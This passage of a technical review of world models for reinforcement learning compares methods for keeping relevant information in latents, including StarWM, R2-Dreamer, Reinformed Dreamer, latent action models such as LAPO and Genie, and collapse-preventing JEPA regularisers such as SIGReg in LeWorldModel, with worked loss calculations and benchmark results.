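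It is hard to decide which information belongs in which latent. Zhang and colleagues argue that these methods put two training signals in constant conflict, because reconstruction pushes the encoder to keep everything while the other losses push particular content into particular latents. The result depends on how the designer balances them. Denoised MDPs also needs rewards to separate the latents, so Zhang and colleagues could not test it on NoisyShape, which has none. Separation by reward misses the cable for the same reason value equivalence does.

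StarWM is designed to remove the conflict by using the signals to train different parameters. An attention module weights each region of the image to select which regions enter an RSSM. This module is trained to infer the agent's action from consecutive frames and to tell consecutive frames apart from unrelated ones. Reconstruction trains the RSSM to represent what the selected regions look like, but it cannot change which regions are selected. A separate small VAE reconstructs the rest of the image and is discarded during rollouts.

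On NoisyShape, StarWM kept colour, shape and size almost perfectly through 15 steps but discarded most information about position, which was random. When Zhang and colleagues made the position follow a predictable path, the model kept that too, so it was able to represent position. Each simplified version of the model they tried was less accurate on at least one attribute.

Neither of StarWM's default tasks uses reward, which helps with the cable but may be a problem for the light. The robot's actions never change the light, so the model can infer actions without encoding it. Zhang and colleagues found that adding reward prediction helped StarWM track relevant objects that the agent does not control. It also made StarWM perform as well as or better than methods without reconstruction when the background video played in order.

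### Hybrid-RSSM

Sun and colleagues combined bisimulation with masking in Hybrid-RSSM. The method divides a sequence of frames into blocks, each covering a small area for a short time, and hides some blocks at random. One branch of the model reads the masked frames, and another reads the complete frames using a slowly updated copy of the first branch's parameters. The model is trained to make the two branches' latents match, so it has to infer the hidden content without reconstructing the pixels. A further loss applies the bisimulation rule, and the model also predicts reward and whether the episode continues.

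Sun and colleagues' theoretical argument for masking assumes that it hides only irrelevant details. Random masking doesn't guarantee that, and it is more likely to hide small objects completely. If it hides half the blocks, an object inside a single block disappears half the time, while one spread over four blocks disappears completely only about 6% of the time. In a task where a cart has to swing up a thin pole in front of distracting videos, Hybrid-RSSM did slightly worse than two other methods, and Sun and colleagues suggest that the masking may have hidden the pole.

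They also tested two simulated robot-arm tasks with photographs of real homes in the background. The scores after 100,000 training steps, with standard deviations, were:

| Method | Lift Cube | Turn Faucet |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid-RSSM | 284 ± 85 | 278 ± 97 |
| TIA | 274 ± 173 | 47 ± 23 |
| Denoised MDPs | 155 ± 71 | 71 ± 27 |

DreamerV3 scored 138 ± 83 on Turn Faucet, more than TIA or Denoised MDPs, the two methods that separate relevant from irrelevant factors. Splitting the latents can therefore hurt performance more than reconstructing everything does. But the comparison uses few training runs, three each for TIA and Denoised MDPs and six each for Hybrid-RSSM and DreamerV3. Removing either the masking or the bisimulation loss made Hybrid-RSSM worse on control tasks with distracting backgrounds, which suggests that neither is enough by itself.

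### R2-Dreamer and very small objects

R2-Dreamer is DreamerV3 with a different source of information for the latents. Morihira and colleagues removed the image decoder and kept the RSSM, the reward and continuation losses, and the two clipped KL losses. The encoder turns each frame into a list of numbers, e_t, called an embedding. A linear layer, the projector, then tries to recover this embedding from the memory and the latent together, producing k_t. The new loss is

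L_BT = Σ_i (1 − C_ii)² + α Σ_{i≠j} C_ij²

where C_ij is the correlation between the i-th number in k_t and the j-th number in e_t. The model computes the correlations over a training batch of 16 sequences of 64 steps, or 1,024 frames. The first sum is zero when each number in k_t is perfectly correlated with its counterpart in e_t. The second discourages different numbers from carrying the same information, which is why Morihira and colleagues call the method redundancy reduction. It adapts Barlow Twins, an earlier method for learning image representations.

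For an embedding with two uncorrelated numbers, a perfect match gives a loss of 0. If k_t doesn't vary, every correlation is zero and the loss is 2, so a constant latent state is penalized. If both numbers in k_t copy the first number in e_t, the first sum is 1 and the second is α, which Morihira and colleagues set to 0.0005. The second sum matters more in larger embeddings, because the number of mismatched pairs grows with the square of the embedding's size. With 1,000 numbers and a correlation of 0.1 between every mismatched pair, it contributes about 5.

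Before computing the correlations, the model rescales every number to have a variance of 1. If one number in the embedding responds to a tiny ball and another to a large wall, the loss increases by 1 if the model misses either. In a pixel loss, the wall would count hundreds of times as much as the ball.

The rescaling helps only if the encoder already has a number that responds to the ball. If the embedding and the latent state both omit the ball, they can still match perfectly, and the loss won't reveal the omission. The derivation in *R2-Dreamer* has the same limit because it replaces information about the image with information about the embedding, which can't be larger. The embedding is a fixed target, so this loss's gradients reach the encoder only through the latent state. The encoder also receives gradients from the reward, continuation, dynamics and value losses, which probably matter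 a great deal when the ball is critical to the task.

To test small objects directly, Morihira and colleagues made DMC-Subtle, a version of five tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated control tasks. They reduced the important objects to a few pixels:

| Task | What the agent does | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Ball in Cup | Swings a tethered ball into a cup | Ball size and string width cut to 1/12 |
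| Cartpole | Swings up and balances a pole | Pole width cut to 1/20 |
| Finger Turn | Spins a two-link finger to touch a target | Target size cut to 1/2 |
| Point Mass | Moves a small mass to the centre | Mass size cut to 1/6, goal marker removed |
| Reacher | Guides a two-link arm to a target | Target size cut to 1/3 |

Shrinking a square target to a third of its width cuts both its area and its value in the earlier pixel calculation to a ninth. A 6 × 6 target worth 1.13 nats becomes a 2 × 2 target worth 0.13 nats.

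R2-Dreamer clearly outperformed DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and the other baselines on DMC-Subtle. With objects of normal size, it was only competitive with them on 20 Control Suite tasks and 50 robot-arm tasks from Meta-World. Morihira and colleagues report the scores as learning curves averaged over five training runs, without a table of final values. R2-Dreamer also trained faster, taking 4.4 hours for one million steps of a walking task on a single graphics card, against 7.0 hours for the team's own version of DreamerV3 and 6.6 hours for the official one.

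This pattern fits the explanation that pixel losses neglect small objects, since the advantage was largest where the objects were smallest. The ablations also support it, since adding random image shifts made little difference to R2-Dreamer on the ordinary tasks but clearly hurt it on DMC-Subtle, as expected if shifts damage the details that matter there. But the scores measure whole agents rather than their latents alone. The closest examination of what the agents had learned was a set of maps showing which parts of the image affected the policy. R2-Dreamer's policy responded most strongly to the tiny target, while the other agents' maps were more diffuse. A probe for the target's position would have tested the latents more directly.

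Morihira and colleagues thought R2-Dreamer might handle moving, irrelevant backgrounds but left them to future work. Zhang and colleagues later found otherwise on NoisyShape. With random video frames behind the shape, R2-Dreamer had already lost accuracy about the shape's attributes at the encoding stage, before any rollout. A background that changes completely every frame can occupy much of the embedding, and the redundancy-reduction loss then trains the latent state to record it. NoisyShape has no rewards, so R2-Dreamer lacked signals that it normally uses.

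### Extra information during training

A designer who knows which facts matter can also supply them during training. In a simulator, for example, the exact state is usually available even if the finished agent will see only images. An earlier algorithm, Informed Dreamer, trains the decoder to predict such privileged information from latents that the encoder infers from ordinary observations. In the workshop, a wire from the light's switch could provide this information. The model would then have to predict the switch's state as well as draw the lamp, so the benefit of recording that state would no longer depend only on the lamp's size in the image.

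The new signal's effect on the loss still depends on its scale. If the switch reads 0 or 1 and the decoder assumes a variance of 1, knowing its state reduces the loss by 0.125 nats, less than the 3 × 3 object did. That is enough to justify recording it under DreamerV3's KL weight of 0.1 but not under a full KL penalty. If the readings were 0 and 10, the reduction would be 12.5 nats.

Lambrechts, Bolland and colleagues, in *Reinformed Dreamer* (2026), identify another weakness in Informed Dreamer. Its decoder has to predict privileged information that its encoder never sees. If the observation contains no trace of that information, the decoder can only predict an average, which they compare to posterior collapse. Even when the observation contains some trace, the mismatch makes the lower bound loose and can hinder learning.

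Their remedy is a second encoder that reads the privileged information directly. Training pulls this encoder's latents and the prior towards each other, and does the same for the prior and the ordinary encoder, so the privileged encoder guides the ordinary one through the prior. The ordinary encoder also has to support predictions of the privileged information. After training, the agent uses only the ordinary encoder, so it needs no extra sensors. This arrangement can also help with safety.

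Reinformed Dreamer matched or outperformed both DreamerV3 and Informed Dreamer in all but four of 32 environments, with five training runs in each. It took about 20% longer to train. Scaffolder, which uses two complete world models, took roughly 80% to 120% longer than DreamerV3 and did better in four environments. The observations were mostly incomplete or noisy measurements, such as joint velocities without positions. The tests show that privileged information can help an agent infer a hidden state from its history, but they do not test whether it would make an encoder encode a three-pixel object in an image.

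## Video world models that ignore inferred actions, from 2023

Most online video has no record of the actions behind it, so a world model can't learn directly from it how actions change what happens next. Latent action models infer an action-like variable from the video instead. This variable can also go unused by the rest of the model, or it may describe something the agent didn't do.

### Inferring an action from two frames

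Schmidt and Jiang (2023), in *Learning to Act without Actions*, introduced Latent Action Policies (LAPO), which trains two networks together. The inverse model sees two consecutive frames and infers a latent action. The forward model sees only the first frame and the latent action, and has to rebuild the second frame:

z_t = inverse(o_t, o_{t+1})

ô_{t+1} = forward(o_t, z_t)

Training minimises the squared error between the rebuilt frame and the real one. Both networks also see one earlier frame, so z_t must carry any information about the second frame that the forward model can't predict from the past. With no limit on z_t, the inverse model could copy the whole second frame into it, so Schmidt and Jiang restricted the latent with a learned codebook, as in a VQ-VAE. In a deterministic environment, the agent's action is a very short description of what changed, and they expected a restricted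 latent to resemble it.

Schmidt and Jiang trained LAPO on video of 16 games from Procgen, a set of games with randomly generated levels. In most games the latent actions formed clusters that closely matched the real actions. They then trained a policy to imitate the latent actions and a small decoder to translate them into real ones. With fewer than 256 labelled steps, the resulting policy matched one that had learned from 4 million steps of play. The clusters were more fragmented in games where the view follows the player, probably because the latent actions also had to encode scenery that had just come into view.

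### Too loose, too tight, or filled with the wrong thing

*World Models as Native Latent Action Models* (Li, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) describes why it is hard to choose how tight to make the bottleneck on the latent action. A loose bottleneck can leak the future frame, while a tight one can't describe the motion. In between, the latent drifts towards camera motion or other distractors.

Suppose the workshop robot turns left or right while the camera shakes in one of two ways. The two turns differ by 0.5 in 200 pixels, and the two shakes differ by 0.2 in 4,000 pixels. A forward model that has no information about which turn or shake occurred minimizes squared error by predicting the midpoint. Not encoding the turn then adds 200 × 0.25² = 12.5 to the squared error, and not encoding the shake adds 4,000 × 0.1² = 40. A latent with only two codes should therefore encode the shake.

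The warning light causes a different problem. The forward model can't predict when it will come on, so the latent action may record the light as if the robot had switched it on. A planner that searches over latent actions could then "choose" a future in which the light stays off. Kim notes more generally that a model trained only on observed transitions may learn correlations without learning what would happen under other actions.

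### Measuring whether the latent action has any effect

*Genie* (Bruce, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) applied latent actions to 30,000 hours of platform-game video. Its model, which has about 11 billion parameters, turns a single image into a game that a person can play. The player picks one of only eight latent actions at every step, so each action can carry at most ln 8, or about 2.08, nats.

To measure control, Bruce and colleagues generated each video twice, once with the latent actions inferred from the real video and once with random ones. They compared the fourth frame of each version with the real frame:

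ΔPSNR = PSNR(real frame, inferred actions) − PSNR(real frame, random actions)

PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, is measured in decibels and rises as the squared error falls. If the generator ignores the latent, the two versions are equally good on average and ΔPSNR is about zero. Activity and KL measures would not detect that the generator ignores the latent.

One version of Genie had a ΔPSNR of 1.91 decibels, meaning that random actions increased the squared error by about 55%. A version that inferred actions from compressed frames instead of raw pixels scored only 1.33, although its video quality was slightly better on a standard measure. Good video quality is therefore poor evidence that the actions control the video. But a high ΔPSNR doesn't show that the latent represents the agent's action, because a latent that controls camera shake would also raise it.

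### Distractors and a small share of action labels

Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors*, tested LAPO on video in which much of the change is unrelated to the agent's actions. They recorded 5,000 trajectories for each of four simulated control tasks, with moving video backgrounds, a shaking camera and changes in the agent's colour. They scored each method relative to a policy that imitated the true actions for the whole dataset, with that policy's score set to 1.

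LAPO did badly, but Nikulin and colleagues saw no sign that it was copying the next frame. Removing the codebook greatly improved the latent actions on clean video but barely helped on video with distractors. The researchers suggest that a tight bottleneck can even cause the inverse model to encode the background, because the background may explain more of the change between frames than the action does.

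Their modified version, LAOM, does almost the opposite of what LAPO's reasoning implies. It enlarges the latent action from 128 to 8,192 numbers, so that the true action can fit alongside the distractors. It also infers actions from frames up to 10 steps apart, predicts the next frame's latents instead of its pixels, and randomly shifts and rotates the training images. A linear probe for the true actions improved eightfold. Control performance at most doubled, and was only slightly better than that of a policy trained on the few labelled trajectories alone. The policy has to predict all 8,192 numbers, including those that describe the background, while a probe can pick out just the action.

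Nikulin and colleagues then required a linear layer to predict the true action from the latent during training, using labels for about 2.5% of the data (128 trajectories). Performance improved 4.2-fold on average, and the score reached 0.44. LAOM had already used the same labels, but only after training, to translate latent actions into real ones, so the gain came from using them earlier. Shrinking the latent from 8,192 numbers to 64 reduced performance by 16% with early labels and by 63% without them.

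These labels came from the same simulated body as the unlabelled video, which is rarely possible with online video. When the video came from three other bodies, early labels still helped, but the final policy was no better than one trained on the labels alone. The labelled model also kept enough of the background for a decoder to redraw it, whereas an inverse model trained only on known actions discarded the background.

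The "requires" in the title is an empirical claim about the methods tested. *On the Identifiability of Latent Action Policies* (2025) proves that a version of LAPO's objective with an added entropy term can identify suitable action representations under certain conditions. Labels are therefore not necessary in principle, but the proof does not cover video that violates those conditions.

### Why a pretrained generator bypasses a new latent

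LAPO trains its forward model from scratch. Later researchers replaced that model with a large video generator that already produces realistic video, which made the latent easier to ignore.

In *Co-Evolving Latent Action World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) joined a new inverse model to OpenSora, a pretrained video generator, and trained both together. Use of the codebook of latent actions rose briefly, then fell until nearly every transition received the same code. An inverse model that had already learned good latent actions also deteriorated quickly and recovered only slowly. The collapse did not occur when both networks started from random weights, which suggests that the mismatch between the new latent and the pretrained generator caused it.

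To fix this, they froze the generator for the first 8,000 steps, so that only the inverse model and the layers that feed its output into the generator could learn. Joint training was then stable. This resembles the extra encoder updates that Junxian He and colleagues used for text VAEs in 2019, which also gave the encoder time to catch up.

In Native LAM, Li and colleagues use a single pretrained generator, Kairos 3.1, both to infer latent actions and to rebuild video from them. To infer an action, they append a short list of learnable vectors, called registers, to the video's internal representation. Information passes from the video representation to the registers but not back. A small network then converts the registers' final values into the latent action, which has 32 vectors of 128 numbers each for a whole clip. That is about 2,000 times fewer numbers than the generator normally processes.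 To rebuild the clip, the generator receives the first frame, the latent action and a noisy version of the later frames, but no text description.

The generator was already trained on a lot of robot video, so it can predict a plausible movement from the first frame alone. The registers and the layers around them start with random weights and at first provide no useful information. According to Li and colleagues, training therefore suppresses this new pathway, the gradients needed to train the registers vanish, and the generator stops responding to the latent.

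They call this posterior collapse, but their loss has no KL term or prior, so it doesn't penalize storing information in the latent. The first frame rarely determines everything that follows, so an informative latent should be able to lower the loss. Bypassing the latent is therefore a failure of training, unlike the empty latents that Chen and colleagues showed can be optimal in a VAE.

### A clip and its retimed copy

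Li and colleagues address this by pairing each clip with a copy that starts from the same frame but moves differently, which makes the first frame a poor predictor of the rest of the clip. The copy uses only real frames from the same video, and may hold the first frame throughout, pause partway, change speed, or run backwards into the preceding frames. The model infers a latent action from each clip separately, then rebuilds both clips using the same first frame, random noise ε and diffusion time τ.

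As in Dreamer 4, τ sets the mix of video and noise, but here it is the share of noise, so τ = 1 means pure noise. The generator predicts the noise ε minus the video. Suppose 100 pixels are 1 in a clip where the robot moves and 0 in a clip where it stays still. At τ = 1, the generator's inputs for the two clips are identical apart from the latent. If it ignores the latent, it must give the same answer for both, and its best answer is wrong by 0.5 on each of those pixels. Using the latent can remove that error completely.

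Li and colleagues say that the two problems are identical except for the latent, which is strictly true only at τ = 1. At τ = 0.5, the average of those 100 pixels is 0.5 higher in the moving clip, and the noise in that average has a standard deviation of 0.05. The movement is then detectable in the generator's noisy input, so the generator doesn't need the latent. At τ = 0.9, the difference is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.09, so the input reveals much less about the movement.

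Sharing the noise between the two clips probably reduces the variance of each training step's comparison, but it doesn't change the average loss, because the loss adds the two clips' errors. The model learns to use the latent mainly because different futures follow the same first frame.

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *One Prior, Two Dynamics*, address the leak through the noisy input by training the forward model mostly at high noise levels. Dreamer 4, which learns from recorded actions, gives those levels little weight. Jiang and colleagues also have the model predict all later frames together from a clean first frame, because a model that sees each previous frame clearly can reduce its error by copying that frame.

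Retimed pairs don't solve the problem of distractors. Retiming a video also retimes the camera's movement and everything in the background, so tracking the background can be enough to distinguish the two clips. Li and colleagues' second source of supervision is more specific. For two of their 46 training sources, a small network predicts from the latent action how the robot's hand moves and turns and how its gripper opens or closes. They recompute these targets for the retimed copy, so the target for a still clip is zero motion. The weight of this loss rises gradually to 0.1 over the first 2,000 steps.

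### Evidence from rollouts and benchmarks

The direct evidence that the pairs prevent collapse comes from one clip, in which a robot's left arm grasps a tissue. Li and colleagues inferred one latent action from this clip and another from a still copy, then generated a video from each:

| Training | Latent from the moving clip | Latent from the still copy |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 steps without pairs | Arm reaches for a cup | Arm reaches for a cup |
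| 2,000 steps with pairs | Arm reaches for a cup | Arm stays still |
| 13,000 steps with pairs | Arm grasps the tissue | Arm stays still |

Without pairs, the generator produced the same wrong movement from both latents, as expected if it ignored them. By 2,000 steps with pairs, it had learned to distinguish moving from staying still, but not yet which movement to make. This fits the design, since a clip and its still copy differ only in whether there is movement.

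The comparison is only qualitative, as Li and colleagues don't report a measure such as ΔPSNR over many clips. They also don't show the run without pairs at 13,000 steps, so it might have recovered later, as one of Wang and colleagues' models slowly did. The finished model does respond to its latents in other examples. It can repeat a movement from one video with a different robot or in a different scene, and blending a still latent with a moving one produces a smaller movement.

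Benchmark results show more clearly that the latents carry information about actions. On LARY, a benchmark that probes frozen latents, Native LAM classified actions correctly 71.8% of the time, against 70.8% for the best earlier latent action model. Its average normalised error in predicting robot movements was 0.25, against 0.37, and none of the four datasets in that test was part of its training data. But LARY doesn't test whether the generator uses the latents, and Jiang and colleagues found that better probe results did not always mean better control over generated video. Li and colleagues also report no LARY score for a version without pairs. The robot-motion loss trains the latents to predict much the same quantities that LARY's movement test measures, and Li and colleagues leave the separate contribution of that loss to future work.

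Li and colleagues also used the latents to pretrain a robot policy. In simulation, after training on clean demonstrations, the policy succeeded in 74.0% of trials, against 68.5% for a comparable policy without this pretraining. On a real robot it stacked three blocks in 23 of 30 trials, against 20, and put a pair of shoes in a box in 27 of 30, against 24. The latents are evidently useful for control, although three extra successes in 30 trials could be due to chance. The policy never runs the video generator, so its success can't show whether the generator follows the latent action.

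## Prediction without reconstruction, and how total collapse is prevented, 2025 and 2026

A joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, predicts the latents of future observations without reconstructing the observations. Yann LeCun proposed the design in 2022. In the Dreamer agents up to DreamerV3, reconstruction supplied most of the information in the latents, so a model without a decoder needs something else to keep its latents from becoming constant.

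### The case for predicting latents

Suppose the workshop robot's camera also sees a screen of 1,000 pixels that flicker at random between 0 and 1. The best forecast for each pixel is ½, which leaves a total squared error of 250 however long the model trains. The warning light changes 20 pixels by 0.3, so a forecast halfway between on and off adds an error of only 20 × 0.15² = 0.45. Almost all the loss of a model that predicts pixels would therefore come from the flicker. A JEPA's encoder can leave the flicker out, so the predictor doesn't have to forecast it.

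*A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a statistical argument for predicting latents rather than raw input. It derives an upper limit on how far a planner's actions fall short of the best ones. The two main parts of this limit are an approximation error and a sample error. The approximation error shrinks as the latent gets wider, because a narrow latent can't represent every relation between one state and the next. The sample error typically grows with the width, because a wider model needs more data. Predicting the raw input is the extreme case, with no approximation error and the largest sample error. In the paper's experiments, predicting latents was more robust when observations were unpredictable and when planning was difficult. The theory assumes a penalty against collapse that differs from those most JEPAs use. For plans of several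 steps, it also assumes that each action has only one possible outcome.

### Why a constant encoder has zero loss

The prediction loss compares the forecast with the latent that the encoder computes from the next frame:

L_pred = ‖pred(enc(o_t), a_t) − enc(o_{t+1})‖²

In Zhu's example of representation collapse, the encoder and the predictor both always output c, so this becomes

L_pred = ‖c − c‖² = 0

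No encoder can score better. But a planner that uses this model has no basis for choosing between action sequences, because every sequence ends at the same latent as the goal and so appears to reach it.

The loss also falls when the encoder moves only part of the way towards this solution. If the encoder multiplies all its latents by 0.1 and the predictor adjusts to the new scale, the loss falls a hundredfold, even though the latents carry the same information and the forecasts are no more accurate.

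*LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) distinguishes complete collapse, in which all inputs get nearly the same latent, from dimensional collapse, in which the latents vary only within a smaller subspace. For example, an encoder has collapsed dimensionally if its 192 outputs are all copies of one number that varies with the input.

### Slow targets, stop-gradients and frozen encoders

One common safeguard computes the target with a second encoder whose parameters slowly follow those of the first. After each update, each of its parameters might move 1% of the way towards the first encoder's value. If the first encoder then stopped changing, the second would close about 63% of the gap in 100 updates. A stop-gradient on the target prevents training from reducing the loss directly by moving the target towards the forecast. *stable-worldmodel* (2026), which describes a software platform for world-model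 research, notes that TD-MPC2 uses stop-gradient targets.

Neither safeguard rules out the constant solution, but both make training less likely to reach it. If the first encoder outputs c for every input, the second eventually does too, and the loss is zero. Balestriero and LeCun report that earlier image models collapsed to chance-level accuracy when researchers removed the slow encoder and the predictor, so these parts clearly matter in practice. But in *LeWorldModel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) point out that training with a slow target and stop-gradients does not, in general, minimise any well-defined objective. That makes it hard to tell from the loss whether training is going well.

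DINO-WM avoids collapse by training only the predictor. Its latents come from DINOv2, an image encoder already trained on about 142 million images. Because these targets are fixed and differ between frames, a constant prediction would be wrong.

The drawback is that the predictor can't recover information the encoder leaves out. If DINOv2 gave identical latents to frames with the warning light on and off, no amount of robot data would separate them, even if the light was clearly visible in the images. DINO-WM's latents are also large. Maes and colleagues' model uses about 200 times fewer vectors per image and plans up to 48 times faster.

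### Penalising low variance and covariance

VICReg, a method from 2022 for training image encoders, penalises collapse directly. For each coordinate of the latent it computes the standard deviation s over the training batch and adds a penalty of

max(0, 1 − s)

A constant coordinate therefore adds 1 to the penalty, and a coordinate with a standard deviation of at least 1 adds nothing. Shrinking all the latents no longer helps. A second penalty, on the covariance between different coordinates, stops the encoder from satisfying the first by outputting many copies of one number.

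PLDM, an earlier JEPA world model, combines both penalties with the prediction loss and four other terms. Maes and colleagues object that this leaves six weights to tune. They tried 256 combinations on one task and still found the training losses noisy.

Variances and covariances also describe a distribution incompletely. In an example from Balestriero and LeCun, the latents form an X. Suppose the first coordinate, x, is a standard normal number and the second, y, is x or −x with equal probability. Each coordinate has variance 1 and their covariance is 0, which satisfies both penalties, yet every latent lies on one of two lines. Projecting the latents onto a diagonal shows the problem, because (x + y)/√2 is exactly zero half the time. This would practically never happen if x and y were independent normal numbers.

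### SIGReg, step by step

Sketched Isotropic Gaussian Regularization (SIGReg), introduced by Balestriero and LeCun, tests for defects along many such directions. Its target is an isotropic Gaussian, whose coordinates are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Testing a high-dimensional distribution directly takes a lot of computation, so SIGReg uses one-dimensional tests instead.

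It starts by drawing M random directions, each a vector u of length 1. For each direction, it projects the N latents in the batch onto u, which gives N numbers, h_1 to h_N. If the latents follow the target distribution, these numbers follow a standard normal distribution for any u.

To check this, SIGReg computes the characteristic function of the projected numbers, an average of waves of frequency t:

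φ(t) = (1/N) Σ_n e^{i t h_n}

For a standard normal distribution this function is e^{−t²/2}. SIGReg measures the squared difference between the two, weights it by a function w(t) that keeps the total finite, and adds it up over a range of frequencies:

T = ∫ w(t) |φ(t) − e^{−t²/2}|² dt

The penalty is the average of T over the M directions. Training draws new directions at every step.

If the encoder outputs zero for every frame, φ(t) is 1 at every frequency. At t = 2 the target is 0.135, so the squared difference is about 0.75. For the X-shaped latents, φ(2) along the diagonal is about 0.51, which gives a squared difference of 0.14. A large batch that matches the target would give a squared difference near zero in both cases.

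If the projections match in every direction, the whole distribution matches, by a theorem of Cramér and Wold. Training uses a limited number of directions, but these can be redrawn at every step. Balestriero and LeCun found that as few as 16 new directions per step could outperform a fixed set of thousands.

### What LeJEPA proves

Balestriero and LeCun argue that the isotropic Gaussian is the best target distribution for latents when nobody knows what they will be used for. Their first proof, for linear probes, holds the total variance of the latents fixed. The uncertainty in the probe's weights is then proportional to the sum of 1/λ over the directions of the latent space, where λ is the variance in each direction. With two directions, the sum is 2 if the variances are 1 and 1, and about 10.5 if they are 1.9 and 0.1. Unequal variances also increase the worst-case bias of a probe trained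 with a penalty on large weights.

The second proof covers two kinds of nonlinear probe, which predict a quantity by averaging over nearby latents. Among distributions with the same total variance, only the isotropic Gaussian minimises the leading term of the probe's average squared bias, or an upper bound on it for one of the two kinds. This result requires independent samples, a smooth distribution, a smooth quantity to predict and a small neighbourhood. For the nearest-neighbour probe, the quantity must also be equally likely to change in any direction of the latent space.

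These results concern how to arrange information that the latents already hold. In the linear case, for example, the proof compares latents that capture the same features at different scales. It doesn't show that the encoder captured the warning light, and a model can satisfy SIGReg while omitting a particular variable.

The assumption of equal importance may also be too cautious. Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, argue that it is justified only for the worst possible task, but natural tasks have structure that unequal variances can help capture. They split the Gaussian target into separate penalties on the length and direction of the latents, and a third penalty that makes the two independent. With all three penalties, accuracy was 80.0% on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories. Dropping the independence penalty raised accuracy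 to 81.0%, even though it moved the latents further from a Gaussian.

SIGReg worked well as a safeguard against collapse in Balestriero and LeCun's experiments. They trained about 50 image encoders of eight types on a small ten-category dataset, without slow targets or stop-gradients. All of them reached 91.5% to 95% accuracy with a linear probe, which a collapsed encoder could not do.

### LeWorldModel

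Maes and colleagues applied SIGReg to a world model that learns from camera images and recorded actions, without rewards. The complete loss has two terms:

L = ‖ẑ_{t+1} − z_{t+1}‖² + λ SIGReg(Z)

Here ẑ_{t+1} is the predicted latent, z_{t+1} is the encoder's latent for the next frame, Z is the batch of latents, and λ is 0.1. SIGReg uses 1,024 directions, but changing that number made little difference, so λ is the only weight that needs tuning. Gradients flow through every part of the loss, including the target.

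LeWorldModel has 15 million parameters and trains on one graphics card in a few hours. Its encoder turns each 224-by-224 image into 192 numbers. Each training batch contains 128 short sequences of four frames, with five actions between consecutive frames. SIGReg compares latents at the same position in different sequences, which fits the assumption of independent samples better than comparing successive frames of one video.

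LeWorldModel searches for actions much as PlaNet does, but it has no predicted rewards, so it ranks action sequences by how close they end to the latent of a goal image. It samples 300 sequences per round, keeps the best 30, and runs up to 30 rounds. The whole search takes less than a second.

Maes and colleagues tested it on four simulated tasks. In Push-T, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position, its success rate was 18% higher than PLDM's, and it beat a version of DINO-WM that received measurements of the agent's own state. It did better than both rivals on Reacher, in which a two-jointed arm moves to a target pose. DINO-WM was slightly better at moving a cube with a robot arm. Probes showed that the latents had not collapsed. On Push-T, the probes recovered the agent's location and the block's location and angle, each with a correlation of at least 0.99 with the true values.

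LeWorldModel did worst, relative to its rivals, on the simplest task, Two-Room, in which an agent has to pass through a door to reach a target in the next room. The agent's position is only two numbers. Maes and colleagues suggest that such simple data can't easily fill a 192-dimensional Gaussian, and that forcing the latents to match one may leave them less structured. The latents did contain the agent's position, which a linear probe recovered with a correlation of 0.996, so the planner's difficulty was in using that information.

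### How strongly SIGReg resists collapse

SIGReg is much better at preventing collapse than at reversing it, because its penalty for complete collapse is large but has a weak gradient. If all projections are exactly zero, moving one latent slightly changes, to first order, only the imaginary part of φ(t), while the mismatch is in the real part. The gradient is therefore zero, and it is still small when the latents are close to zero.

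*VISReg* (Wu, Balestriero and Levine, 2026) addresses this with a variant that controls scale and shape separately. Its scale term is (1 − s)² for each coordinate, where s is again the standard deviation over the batch. At s = 0.01 the slope of this term is −1.98, so it pushes strongly towards more variation when the latents have nearly collapsed. To control shape, VISReg rescales the latents, projects them onto random directions as SIGReg does, sorts the projected values, and compares them with the values expected from a standard normal distribution. Wu and colleagues found VISReg more stable than SIGReg and VICReg, particularly on low-quality datasets, but their experiments used image encoders, not world models.

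Dimensional collapse is harder to detect. Das and Chaudhari built batches of 256 latents with 64 coordinates each, confined them to a smaller subspace, and adjusted them to minimize SIGReg. Every batch confined to 48 dimensions passed the test for isotropy, as did 90% of those confined to 32. Using more random directions didn't improve detection, but increasing the batch size to 1,024 did.

The reason is that missing dimensions show up as differences in variance from one random direction to another. If latents with d coordinates vary in only r dimensions, these differences have a variance of

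2(d − r) / (r(d + 2))

while sampling noise in a batch of N latents has a variance of about 2/N. Neither depends on the number of directions. With LeWorldModel's 192 coordinates and batches of 128, losing half the dimensions would give a signal of 0.010 against noise of 0.016.

This comparison covers a single batch, and a weak signal can add up over thousands of batches. In the image encoders that Das and Chaudhari examined, however, the effective dimension of the latents stayed well below d throughout training, so the signal did not produce full isotropy. Das and Chaudhari have not tested world models.

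### When some coordinates should be empty

SIGReg and VICReg treat all coordinates alike and push each one to vary. Achituve, Dikstein and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Latent Capacity for World Models*, questioned whether a world model benefits from this. Their Adaptive LeWorldModel keeps a wide latent but learns to use only the first k coordinates, called a prefix.

A small additional network looks at a sequence of frames and outputs a probability for each allowed prefix length. Training samples a length k from these probabilities and sets all later coordinates to zero. The predictor receives only this prefix and the action, but it has to predict the entire next latent. Information that helps with prediction is therefore most useful near the front, where it survives most often. For example, suppose one fact reduces the prediction error by 3 and another by 1, and that training always keeps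 the first coordinate but keeps the last only a quarter of the time. Putting the more useful fact first saves 3 + 0.25 = 3.25 on average, and the opposite order saves only 1 + 0.75 = 1.75. (This assumes that the two savings simply add up.)

Ordinary SIGReg would work against this, because it penalises coordinates that are often zero. Achituve and colleagues replaced its target with a mixture that has one component for each prefix length k, in which the first k coordinates follow a standard Gaussian and the rest are exactly zero. If a latent has four coordinates and lengths 1 to 4 are equally likely, the target variances are 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. The designer can make short prefixes more likely, which lowers the later variances further. The rest of the procedure, including the random directions and characteristic functions, is unchanged.

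Achituve and colleagues first tried the method on two simulated oscillators, whose state is two positions and two velocities. Each observation had ten numbers, six of them noisy. With eight latent coordinates, the adaptive model concentrated the state in the first four, from which a linear probe recovered it with an R² of 0.983. LeWorldModel matched this with exactly four coordinates (0.980), but fell to 0.930 with six and 0.904 with eight. Its latents were nearly isotropic at every width, so it had filled the extra coordinates with variation that the four-number state did not need, and the state became harder to recover. These figures come from one training run, though the researchers report that other runs gave similar results.

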